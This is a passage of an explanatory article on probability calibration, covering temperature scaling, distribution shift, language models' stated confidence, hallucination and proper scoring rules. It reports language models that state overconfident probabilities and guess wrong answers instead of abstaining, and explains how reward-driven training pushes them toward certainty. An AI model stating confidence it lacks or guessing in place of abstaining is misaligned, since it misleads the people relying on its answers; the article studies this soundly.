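With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the ordinary softmax (T = 1) gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2 they become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second.

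Guo and colleagues measured the following top-label ECEs before and after temperature scaling:

| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 photographs | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 photographs | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet photographs | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Word-averaging network | 20 News articles | 8.02% | 4.11% |
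| Word-averaging network | Reuters articles | 0.85% | 0.91% |

A more flexible correction can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling replaces each score with a weighted sum of all the scores, which takes about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. When fitted to 5,000 held-out images, it raised the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 25.5%.

Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the classifier predicts the same classes and makes the same mistakes. The division also adds no information about individual inputs. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 to a group of wrist scans, half of which have an f*(x) of 0.6 and half 0.8. Recalibration can lower the 0.9 to 0.7, which is right for the group overall. But it cannot separate the two halves, because it uses only the original prediction, which is the same for both.

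This limit applies to every method that adjusts a finished classifier's probabilities without using the inputs. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected value of a proper scoring rule into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error reflects how poorly the predictions separate inputs with different outcomes. Recalibration can never reduce refinement error. It leaves refinement error unchanged if different predictions stay different, and may increase it if they merge.

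The merging can do real damage even while the ECE improves. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) reports an example, a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet recalibrated with 25,000 examples:

| Method | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.80% | 0.869 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.97% | 0.741 |
| Histogram binning | 4.50% | 2.390 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.32% | 1.462 |
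| Splines | 1.78% | 0.711 |

Histogram binning gives all predictions in a bin the same new value, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, both cut the ECE by well over half, but their log loss was far worse than with no recalibration. Splines, which fit a smooth curve, had the best ECE and log loss. The ECE before recalibration was more than twice what Guo and colleagues found for a network of the same design on the same data set, so design and data set alone do not determine how well calibrated a network will be.

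*CalArena* compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by the Brier score after recalibration. Smooth corrections generally beat those based on bins. For image classifiers with several classes, the best method was a form of matrix scaling with penalties that limit overfitting. It beat about 95% of its competitors on average, while leaving the probabilities uncorrected beat fewer than 20%. For older kinds of two-class classifier on tabular data, no method consistently improved the original probabilities.

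### Newer image classifiers

Some later deep networks are better calibrated than the earlier, overconfident ones. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words, were among the most accurate and best calibrated. Their advantage remained after temperature scaling. Within most families of networks, larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

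More pretraining data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one ResNet design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, its ECE on ImageNet was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They concluded that a network's architecture strongly influences its calibration.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet, rather than overconfident like earlier classifiers. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE (0.016 against 0.021). Most of its calibration error was thus a general underconfidence that one constant could correct. Hekler and colleagues did not determine whether this underconfidence came from the architecture,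 the pretraining or the techniques used against overfitting.

Results on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images. On ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images, Hekler and colleagues found that the two convolutional networks they tested, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Recalibration worked about as well on the skin images as on everyday photographs, but less well on the ultrasound, X-ray and retinal images. Splines had worked better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods on the medical images.

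### When the data change

A calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated even if neither the classifier nor f*(x) changes. Suppose a hospital's classifier predicts 0.7 for a group of scans, and f*(x) is 0.6 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half. The prediction is calibrated because f*(x) is 0.7 on average. At a second hospital, f*(x) is 0.8 for three quarters of the scans that receive 0.7 and 0.6 for the rest. The outcome there occurs in 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 75% of cases, so the same prediction is too low. Calibration therefore depends on both the classifier and the data distribution. Any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it is applied to in use is called distribution shift.

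Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how much damage shift can do. They corrupted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity, and they also altered data on the clicks that online advertisements receive. Calibration generally worsened as the corruption grew stronger. The table gives the median ECE over all corrupted versions of each data set, and the level that a quarter of the versions exceeded:

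| Data | Median, original | Median, temperature-scaled | Upper quarter, original | Upper quarter, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Advertisements | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.149 |

Temperature scaling fitted on clean data still improved calibration on the images, but it left large errors under strong corruption. It made calibration worse on the advertising data. Most of the methods tested, when applied to networks trained on handwritten digits, also gave highly confident predictions for images of letters, which belong to none of the classes.

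Some shifts harm calibration less in newer networks. Minderer and colleagues found that it worsened more slowly in Vision Transformers than in most other designs. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, the ECE of the newer, underconfident networks fell as the images became more corrupted. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, so initial underconfidence partly offsets its effect. Recalibrating beforehand removes that underconfidence, and for EVA, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling on clean images raised the ECE under the strongest corruption by 0.034. On corrupted skin images, however, calibration error rose with classification error for every network.

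Counting how often networks disagree is not a reliable way to detect such failures without new labels. Jiang and colleagues had proposed training two networks separately on the same data and using their rate of disagreement to estimate their error rate. If a large collection of such networks is calibrated in a suitable sense, the average rate of disagreement equals the average error rate. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that this reasoning is circular when the data have shifted, because the guarantee requires calibration on the new data. Checking that calibration takes labels from the new data, which could be used to measure the error rate directly.

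Kirsch and Gal also showed that calibration may not carry over to new data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds photographs of the same ten classes from another source. Calibration was markedly worse on CINIC-10. On both datasets, it worsened as they included more of the images on which the networks disagreed, where a warning would be most useful.

### Three kinds of confidence in language models

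A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Researchers measure its confidence in three ways, and good calibration in one does not guarantee it in another:

- Token probabilities are the model's probabilities for the next token. Multiplying them along an answer gives the probability that the model will produce exactly that wording. A model that always names Canberra as Australia's capital may write "Canberra" half the time and "It is Canberra" the other half, so each wording has a probability of only 50%.
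- Probabilities over multiple-choice answers come from the tokens A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to one. The model then acts as a four-class classifier, and the usual definitions and measures of calibration apply.
- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It is generated text like any other, and may match neither of the other two.

Companies often withhold token probabilities from users of their models, so much recent work relies on the confidence that models state in words or numbers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence can be more reliable than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. It also cites broad tests in which models were systematically overconfident and the wording of the request had large effects.

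Training may be part of the explanation. Pretraining teaches a model to predict existing text by minimizing the log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. If 70% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with "yes", the model therefore minimizes its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7. Post-training then often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Suppose "yes" is correct in 70% of such cases and each correct answer earns one point. A model that says "yes" with probability q and "no" otherwise earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q points on average. This average is highest at q = 1, so the training pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, even though "yes" is correct only 70% of the time.

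*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites two studies in which reinforcement learning also made models' stated confidence less well calibrated. Developers can in principle avoid this by basing part of the reward on the model's stated confidence, scored with a proper scoring rule.

### Measurements of stated confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models had to pick one of four answers and give the probability that it was correct. Some questions required spatial reasoning or careful arithmetic, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

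The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and most of its stated probabilities were either near 25% or between 80 and 100%. Newer models have since replaced several of these models, but the study found that newer models are not always better calibrated.

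Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, worse than the random guesser. Only an expected score above 0.25 rules out perfect calibration regardless of accuracy, and Flash-Lite scored 0.367, well above that limit.

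On the unknowable questions, however, the better models were underconfident. They usually stated 25% but were right more often than that. Within the GPT-5 family, the score improved from 0.141 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but worsened slightly to 0.121 at the highest.

Errors were far larger on much harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability of success for each, then spent up to three weeks on the attempts. The researchers excluded 13 problems, most because they had already been solved or were badly formulated. The model solved 9 of the other 87, and the researchers confirmed its solutions with computer-checked proofs.

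| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The average stated probability was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103, giving an ECE of 0.513. These probabilities were still useful for choosing problems. The model solved 4 (24%) of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 0.75, but only 5 (7%) of the other 70. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking.

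If ChatGPT had stated 10.3% for every conjecture, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its numbers would have been useless for deciding which conjectures to try first.

Nine successes are a small sample, and some of the problems shared a method of proof. The study also does not show how the model behaves when its stated confidence is below 50%. Even so, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap between 54 expected solutions and 9 actual ones.

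### Why a calibrated language model states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that one kind of calibration causes language models to hallucinate, or produce plausible false statements. A model is calibrated in this sense if its probabilities for statements match how often such statements occur in text. Such a model must produce some false statements even if its training text contains no errors.

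The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern a birthday that appears there only once. A statistical result due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing implies that about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will concern birthdays that the training text never mentioned. A calibrated model must match that text, so it must give about 20% of its probability to birthdays missing from its training text. The training text doesn't show which of these birthdays are correct. Each person has 365 possible dates and only one is right, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements, and almost one in five birthday statements the model generates will be false.

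The argument gives no such minimum for facts that the training text repeats many times, or for facts that follow from a rule, such as sums. It also applies only if the model generates statements as often as they occur in text. A model could avoid the errors by repeating only birthdays it has seen, or by saying "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the text. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with developers' practice, since post-training tends to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration.

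In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to models that search for information or reason before answering. As an illustration, they asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year.

A model can still state its confidence accurately. If it gives a date with a stated 1 in 365 chance of being right, that confidence is calibrated and the reader is not misled. The conflict is between avoiding false statements and matching the frequencies found in text.

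### Guessing instead of abstaining

Calibration does not measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models may decline to answer. Among the questions a model does not answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The same model ranked second in accuracy on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so high accuracy relative to other models does not ensure a low hallucination rate. In October the firm had measured rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

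A model can be well calibrated despite a high hallucination rate, or poorly calibrated despite a low one. For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first answers all 100, stating 100% confidence in the 60 answers it knows and 0% in its 40 wrong guesses. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%. The second declines the 40 questions it can't answer and gets the other 60 right, but states only 70% confidence in each answer. Its hallucination rate is zero, but its ECE is 0.30.

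The difference arises because calibration describes the confidence attached to an answer, while the hallucination rate depends on what the model does with that confidence. Scoring rules influence whether a model answers or abstains. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model gains by always answering. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If it loses three points, the threshold is 75%. A model needs calibrated confidence to apply such a threshold correctly.

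## What does calibration tell us about total uncertainty?

If a classifier is fully calibrated, its total uncertainty is right on average. In the level set where it predicts the list of probabilities q, the labels occur with those frequencies, so the entropy of the prediction equals the entropy of a label drawn at random from the level set:

H(Y | f(X) = q) = H(q).

If a calibrated classifier gives a surgeon a 0.7 probability that a wrist needs a cast, the uncertainty about whether it does is 0.88 bits, which is the correct amount for anyone who knows only this prediction. Miscalibration makes the amount wrong. If a classifier predicts 0.95 for a group of wrists and only 85% of them need a cast, its predictions have an entropy of 0.29 bits but the labels have an entropy of 0.61 bits, so the classifier understates the uncertainty by more than half.

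Ahdritz and colleagues describe ordinary calibration as purely a guarantee about total uncertainty. With three or more classes, the guarantee requires full calibration rather than only top-label calibration. The earlier classifier always predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), while the classes occur with frequencies (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). It has top-label calibration, but its predictions have 1.57 bits of entropy, while the labels have only 1.36.

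The guarantee applies to the level set as a whole. In the earlier example, equal numbers of scans with an f*(x) of 0.6 and 0.8 receive a prediction of 0.7. Their data noise is 0.97 and 0.72 bits respectively, which averages 0.85 bits, slightly less than the prediction's entropy of 0.88 bits. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so a calibrated prediction may overstate the average data noise in its level set but never understates it.

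The same holds for variance, in place of entropy, when the model predicts a number such as a temperature. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that a calibrated model's variance equals the average true variance of the inputs that receive the same prediction, plus the variance of their true means. If half the inputs have a true mean of 10 and half a true mean of 14, each with a variance of 1, a calibrated model that gives them all the same prediction predicts a mean of 12 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

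### Acting on a calibrated prediction

Calibration has a matching guarantee for decisions. Someone who sees only the prediction does best, on average, by acting as if it were the true probability. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof. Let ℓ(a, 1) be the loss from action a if the label is 1, and ℓ(a, 0) the loss if it is 0. In the level set with prediction p, a fraction p of the labels are 1, so the average loss from action a is

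p · ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p) · ℓ(a, 0).

A person who took p for the true probability would calculate the same number. The action that they expect to have the lowest average loss therefore does have it, and that loss is as large as they expected. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls these two properties "no regrets" and "no surprises".

In the earlier umbrella example, the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella when it stays dry and 0.9 for leaving it at home when it rains. If a calibrated forecast gives a 5% chance of rain, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for leaving the umbrella and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for carrying it, so leaving it is better.

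A better forecast might still have reduced the average loss considerably. Suppose that a quarter of the days with a 5% forecast have a true chance of rain of 20% and the others have none. Someone who could tell these days apart would carry the umbrella only on that quarter, with an average loss of 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02, less than half of 0.045. Simeone stresses that acting on a calibrated prediction is optimal only on average and only among rules that use nothing but the prediction. A doctor who also has information from examining the patient may do better by departing from the prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise warns that the value of calibrated predictions to a decision maker depends on assumptions.

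Conversely, if trusting the predictions is the best policy in every possible decision task, the predictions are calibrated. Suppose it rains on 15% of the days with a 5% forecast. People whose threshold for taking an umbrella lies between 5% and 15% will leave it at home when they should carry it. For any gap between forecast and frequency, some decision task has its threshold inside the gap. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) expresses the same equivalence in terms of "swap regret", the amount a decision maker could have gained by responding to the predictions with a different rule.

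This suggests measuring miscalibration by the harm it can do. The calibration decision loss is the largest average loss that anyone could suffer by trusting the predictions instead of using the best rule based on them, over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu show that it lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.03, it can be anywhere from about 0.0009 to 0.06, and examples come close to both ends:

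- A classifier always predicts 0.5, but 53% of the labels are 1. Someone who wins 1 for guessing the label correctly has no reason to prefer either guess. If they always choose 0, they win 47% of the time when they could have won 53%, a loss of 0.06.
- Predictions are spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1, and each is too high by 0.03. A person with a single threshold decides wrongly only when the prediction falls just above it, about 3% of the time, and each such mistake costs little because the two actions are almost equally good there. The worst-case loss is about 0.0009.

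Someone with a long enough record of predictions and outcomes can also correct the predictions. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), a decision maker learns from experience that the event happens 20% of the time when the prediction is 0.4 and 80% of the time when it is 0.6. The original predictions were misleading, but they still separated two groups with different outcome rates. Calibration error does not measure how well predictions separate such groups, so a second measure is necessary.

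### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty that depends on the label. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score for two classes is (p − y)², where y is the label. If the true probability of label 1 is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

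Only the first part depends on the report p, and it is zero only when p = q. With q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.25.

The absolute difference |p − y| is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. When q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so a forecaster judged by this rule does better by exaggerating.

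The log loss is the other common proper score. Its expected value is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reported probabilities are from the true ones. The expected value of every proper score splits into an entropy and a divergence that is never negative.

Brier's original formula sums the squared differences over all classes, so with two classes it gives twice the values used here. Papers use both versions.

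### Splitting the score

Averaging over many inputs turns the formula for the Brier score into a statement about a classifier. Write C for the fraction of 1s in an input's level set, which is the value that a calibrated classifier would have to predict there. Within the level set, C takes the place of q, so the expected score is (f(X) − C)² + C(1 − C). The average over all level sets is

Brier score = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

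The first term is the calibration error on the squared scale. The second is the refinement error, the part of the score that remains after perfect recalibration. It is large when the cases that receive the same prediction include many 1s and many 0s.

Labels can be mixed within a level set for two reasons: each input may have an uncertain label, or the level set may combine inputs with different true probabilities. Since C is the average of f*(x) over the level set, C(1 − C) equals the average of f*(x)(1 − f*(x)) plus the variance of f*(x). In the level set where f*(x) is 0.6 or 0.8, C(1 − C) is 0.21. The average of 0.24 and 0.16 accounts for 0.20 of this, and the variance of the true probabilities accounts for the other 0.01. The full split is

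Brier score = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[(C − f*(X))²] + E[f*(X)(1 − f*(X))].

The middle term is the grouping loss, the part of a model's expected score that comes from giving the same prediction to inputs whose true probabilities differ. The last term is irreducible noise, the expected score of a predictor that outputs f*(x). No model that uses the same inputs can have a lower expected score.

Researchers developed this formula in stages. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) divided the Brier score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proved that every strictly proper score for two classes splits into calibration and refinement. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended Murphy's three terms to any strictly proper score and any finite number of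 classes. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) added a comparison with the best possible model, which separates grouping loss from irreducible noise.

The three terms call for different remedies, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, explain:

| Term | Brier formula | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | E[(f(X) − C)²] | Recalibrate the finished model |
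| Grouping loss | E[(C − f*(X))²] | Change the model so that it separates more inputs |
| Irreducible noise | E[f*(X)(1 − f*(X))] | Collect more informative inputs or better data |

For log loss, the refinement error is the average entropy of the labels within the level sets. If the model is calibrated, this is also the average entropy of its predictions, which is its total uncertainty. A calibrated model's total uncertainty is therefore its grouping loss plus the data noise. Foglia and colleagues likewise call grouping loss the only epistemic error left in a perfectly calibrated model.

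### One population, three predictors

Consider a population in which half the inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use it to show that a perfectly calibrated predictor can lose a great deal of information. The table compares a constant prediction of 0.5, the exact probabilities, and an overconfident predictor that outputs 1 for the first half and 0 for the second:

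| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Calibration error (squared) | Grouping loss | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 0 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The constant predictor puts everyone into one level set, where the true probabilities differ from their average by 0.4, so its grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The overconfident predictor is off by 0.1 everywhere, which adds only 0.01 to its score. It is miscalibrated but far more informative than the constant predictor. Recalibration would make it exact by replacing 1 with 0.9 and 0 with 0.1, but cannot improve the constant predictor because that gives the same output for every input.

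The constant prediction has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are data noise and 0.53 bits are grouping loss. More than half of the uncertainty in a perfectly calibrated prediction can therefore come from ignorance.

However, an informative predictor can be dangerous to someone who takes its probabilities literally. Suppose the inputs are days, the label is whether it rains, and the loss is 1 for carrying an umbrella needlessly and 19 for getting wet. Carrying the umbrella is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. A person who trusts the constant predictor always carries it and has an average loss of 0.5 a day. A person who trusts the overconfident predictor leaves it at home whenever the forecast is 0. It rains on a tenth of those days, and the average loss over all days is 1.0, twice as much. If the loss is 1 for both mistakes, the constant predictor does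 worse, with an average loss of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for the overconfident predictor.

The choice of proper score matters for the same reason. Under the Brier score, the overconfident predictor beats the constant, with a score of 0.10 compared with 0.25. Under the log loss, its penalty is infinite because it assigns zero probability to outcomes that occur. If it predicted 0.99 and 0.01 instead, its expected log loss would be 0.68 bits, again better than the constant's 1 bit. Bröcker notes that a score can rank miscalibrated forecasts in either order, since one forecast's lack of calibration may outweigh the other's lack of information.

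### Refinement and sharpness

DeGroot and Fienberg introduced refinement to compare calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if randomizing A's forecasts could produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's. Suppose A forecasts a 0.9 chance of rain on half of the days and 0.1 on the other half. On a 0.9 day, someone could announce 0.7 with a probability of 75% and 0.3 otherwise, and do the opposite on a 0.1 day. The announced forecasts would be calibrated, since it would rain on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.7. Nobody could recover A's forecasts from the 0.7s and 0.3s alone.

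The least refined calibrated forecaster predicts rain with the same probability every day, equal to its overall frequency, while the most refined always predicts 0 or 1 and is always right. Some pairs of forecasters between these extremes can't be ranked by refinement, because neither forecaster's predictions can reproduce the other's. A strictly proper score still ranks such a pair, but the ranking may depend on the score.

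Sharpness is a related idea with two meanings. In the first, predictions are sharp if they lie close to 0 or 1, whether or not they are right. In the second, sharpness is the term that Murphy called resolution, which measures how far the outcome frequencies of the level sets differ from the overall frequency. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses the word in this second sense and writes refinement error as the uncertainty of the label minus sharpness. With ȳ for the overall fraction of 1s, the Brier score becomes

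ȳ(1 − ȳ) − E[(C − ȳ)²] + E[(f(X) − C)²].

In the example population, ȳ is 0.5 and the first term is 0.25. The sharpness term is 0 for the constant and 0.16 for the other two predictors, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.10 again.

The two meanings agree for a calibrated classifier because its predictions vary exactly as much as the outcome frequencies. The exact predictor's outputs have a variance of 0.16, equal to its sharpness term. The overconfident predictor's outputs have a variance of 0.25, but its sharpness term is also 0.16. So extreme predictions are evidence of information only once calibration has been checked. The resulting advice is to minimize refinement error subject to calibration, which Silva Filho and colleagues trace to DeGroot and Fienberg.

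The names of these terms are confusing. Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", although a larger value means the forecast is less reliable. Some authors also use "sharpness" or "resolution" to mean the refinement error, which should be small, whereas the sharpness in the formula above should be large.

### Why one number is not enough

Accuracy, calibration error and a proper score each miss differences that another one shows. In the example population, the exact predictor has the same accuracy as the overconfident one and the same calibration error as the constant one. The Brier score, which is a proper score, ranks all three correctly but does not show why a score is poor.

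Two models can have the same Brier score for very different reasons, as an example from Kull and Flach shows. Their model predicts 0.9 for four cases, three of which are positive, and 0.3 for four others, two of which are positive. The true probability is 1 for two of the first four cases and 0.5 for the other six. On the scale used here, the model's Brier score is 0.25, the same as that of the constant in the previous example. Calibration error and grouping loss each contribute 0.03 and noise contributes 0.19, so even the best possible model would score 0.19. In the previous example, the best possible model would score 0.09.

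A classifier with good accuracy and good calibration can still give the wrong probability for individual inputs. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.7 for scans with an f*(x) of 0.55 or 0.85, in equal numbers. It is calibrated, and its accuracy is the best possible because "cast" is the more likely label for every scan. Yet its probability is off by 0.15 each time. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) describe such a classifier in *Beyond calibration* and note that the error can grow as long as the prediction and f*(x) stay on the same side of the decision threshold. A proper score penalizes this error. Here the grouping loss accounts for 0.0225 of the Brier score of 0.21, but someone who sees only the 0.21 cannot tell that the score could be improved.

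### What test data identify

On an ordinary test set, with one label per input, the average score is an unbiased estimate of the expected score, and the overall fraction of 1s gives the uncertainty of the label. The calibration error is harder to estimate, for the reasons given earlier, and Gruber and Buettner point out that it has no unbiased estimator in general. However, the Brier score is an upper bound on the squared calibration error, because the other two terms cannot be negative.

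A change in calibration error is easier to estimate than its level, because recalibration leaves the refinement error unchanged as long as different predictions stay different. Gruber and Buettner therefore measure the improvement in calibration by the improvement in the score. Temperature scaling keeps different predictions different. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, it lowered a network's log loss by about 0.13, so the calibration error measured by log loss fell by the same amount.

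Subtracting the calibration error from the score gives the refinement error, but on a finite test set this estimate tends to be too low. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that splitting a sample's score gives too optimistic a picture of what recalibration could achieve. Suppose half the labels are 1, the predictions are unrelated to the labels, and an analyst sorts 100 cases into ten bins of ten. The true refinement error is 0.25, but the fraction of 1s varies between bins by chance, so the average of C(1 − C) across the bins will be about 0.225, as if the predictions carried some information.

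Predictions and labels alone let us estimate only the sum of the remaining two terms, grouping loss and noise. If a classifier always predicts 0.5 and half the labels are 1, its refinement error is 0.25. All of that error is noise if f*(x) is 0.5 for every input, but it is all grouping loss if f*(x) is always 0 or 1. Perez-Lebel and colleagues make the same point about a Brier score of 0.15, which could belong to an optimal classifier or a poor one. They estimate a lower bound on grouping loss by also using the inputs, as the next section describes.

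Irreducible noise is the same for every model that uses the same inputs, so it cancels when one model's Brier score is subtracted from another's. What remains is the difference in their average squared distance from f*(x), which can be estimated even though f*(x) is unknown. In the example population, the overconfident predictor beats the constant by 0.15, so the test scores alone are enough to conclude that at least 0.15 of the constant's 0.25 was avoidable. Without a better model for comparison, all 0.25 could be noise.

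## Why can calibration not tell noisy data from an ignorant model?

Ahdritz and colleagues use the example of an X-ray classifier to explain the problem. Given a scan, it predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or every scan of this kind may be clear and the classifier may be unable to distinguish patients who need a cast from those who do not.

Suppose the classifier gives 50% to 1,000 scans, drawn at random from a large population of patients. The population could be any of these three, where C lies between the two situations that Ahdritz and colleagues describe:

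| Case | f*(x) | Expected casts | Total uncertainty | Data noise | Model ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 for every scan | 500 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | 1 for half, 0 for half | 500 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 0.7 for half, 0.3 for half | 500 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. In case A, no classifier could improve on 50% using these scans, but in case B a better one could be right every time.

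The number of casts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16 in every case. This is true even in case B, where each scan's label is certain, because a random sample seldom contains exactly 500 scans of each kind. That alone makes the count vary as much as the number of heads in 1,000 coin flips. A researcher who picked exactly 500 of each kind would always count 500 casts, but would have to know beforehand which scans were which.

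### What predictions and labels leave open

Calibration depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction f(X) and the label Y. With two classes, that distribution depends only on how often each prediction p occurs and how often the label is 1 when it does. The second frequency is the average of f*(x) over the inputs that receive the prediction p, so f*(x) matters only through that average. The average is 0.5 in cases A, B and C, so the 1,000 pairs of prediction and label have the same distribution in all three cases, with every prediction equal to 0.5 and the labels distributed like fair coin flips.

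Any statistic computed from those pairs, including the ECE, the accuracy and the Brier score, also has the same distribution in both cases. A test for case B that raises a false alarm in 5% of case A samples will therefore detect case B in only 5% of case B samples, even with ten million scans.

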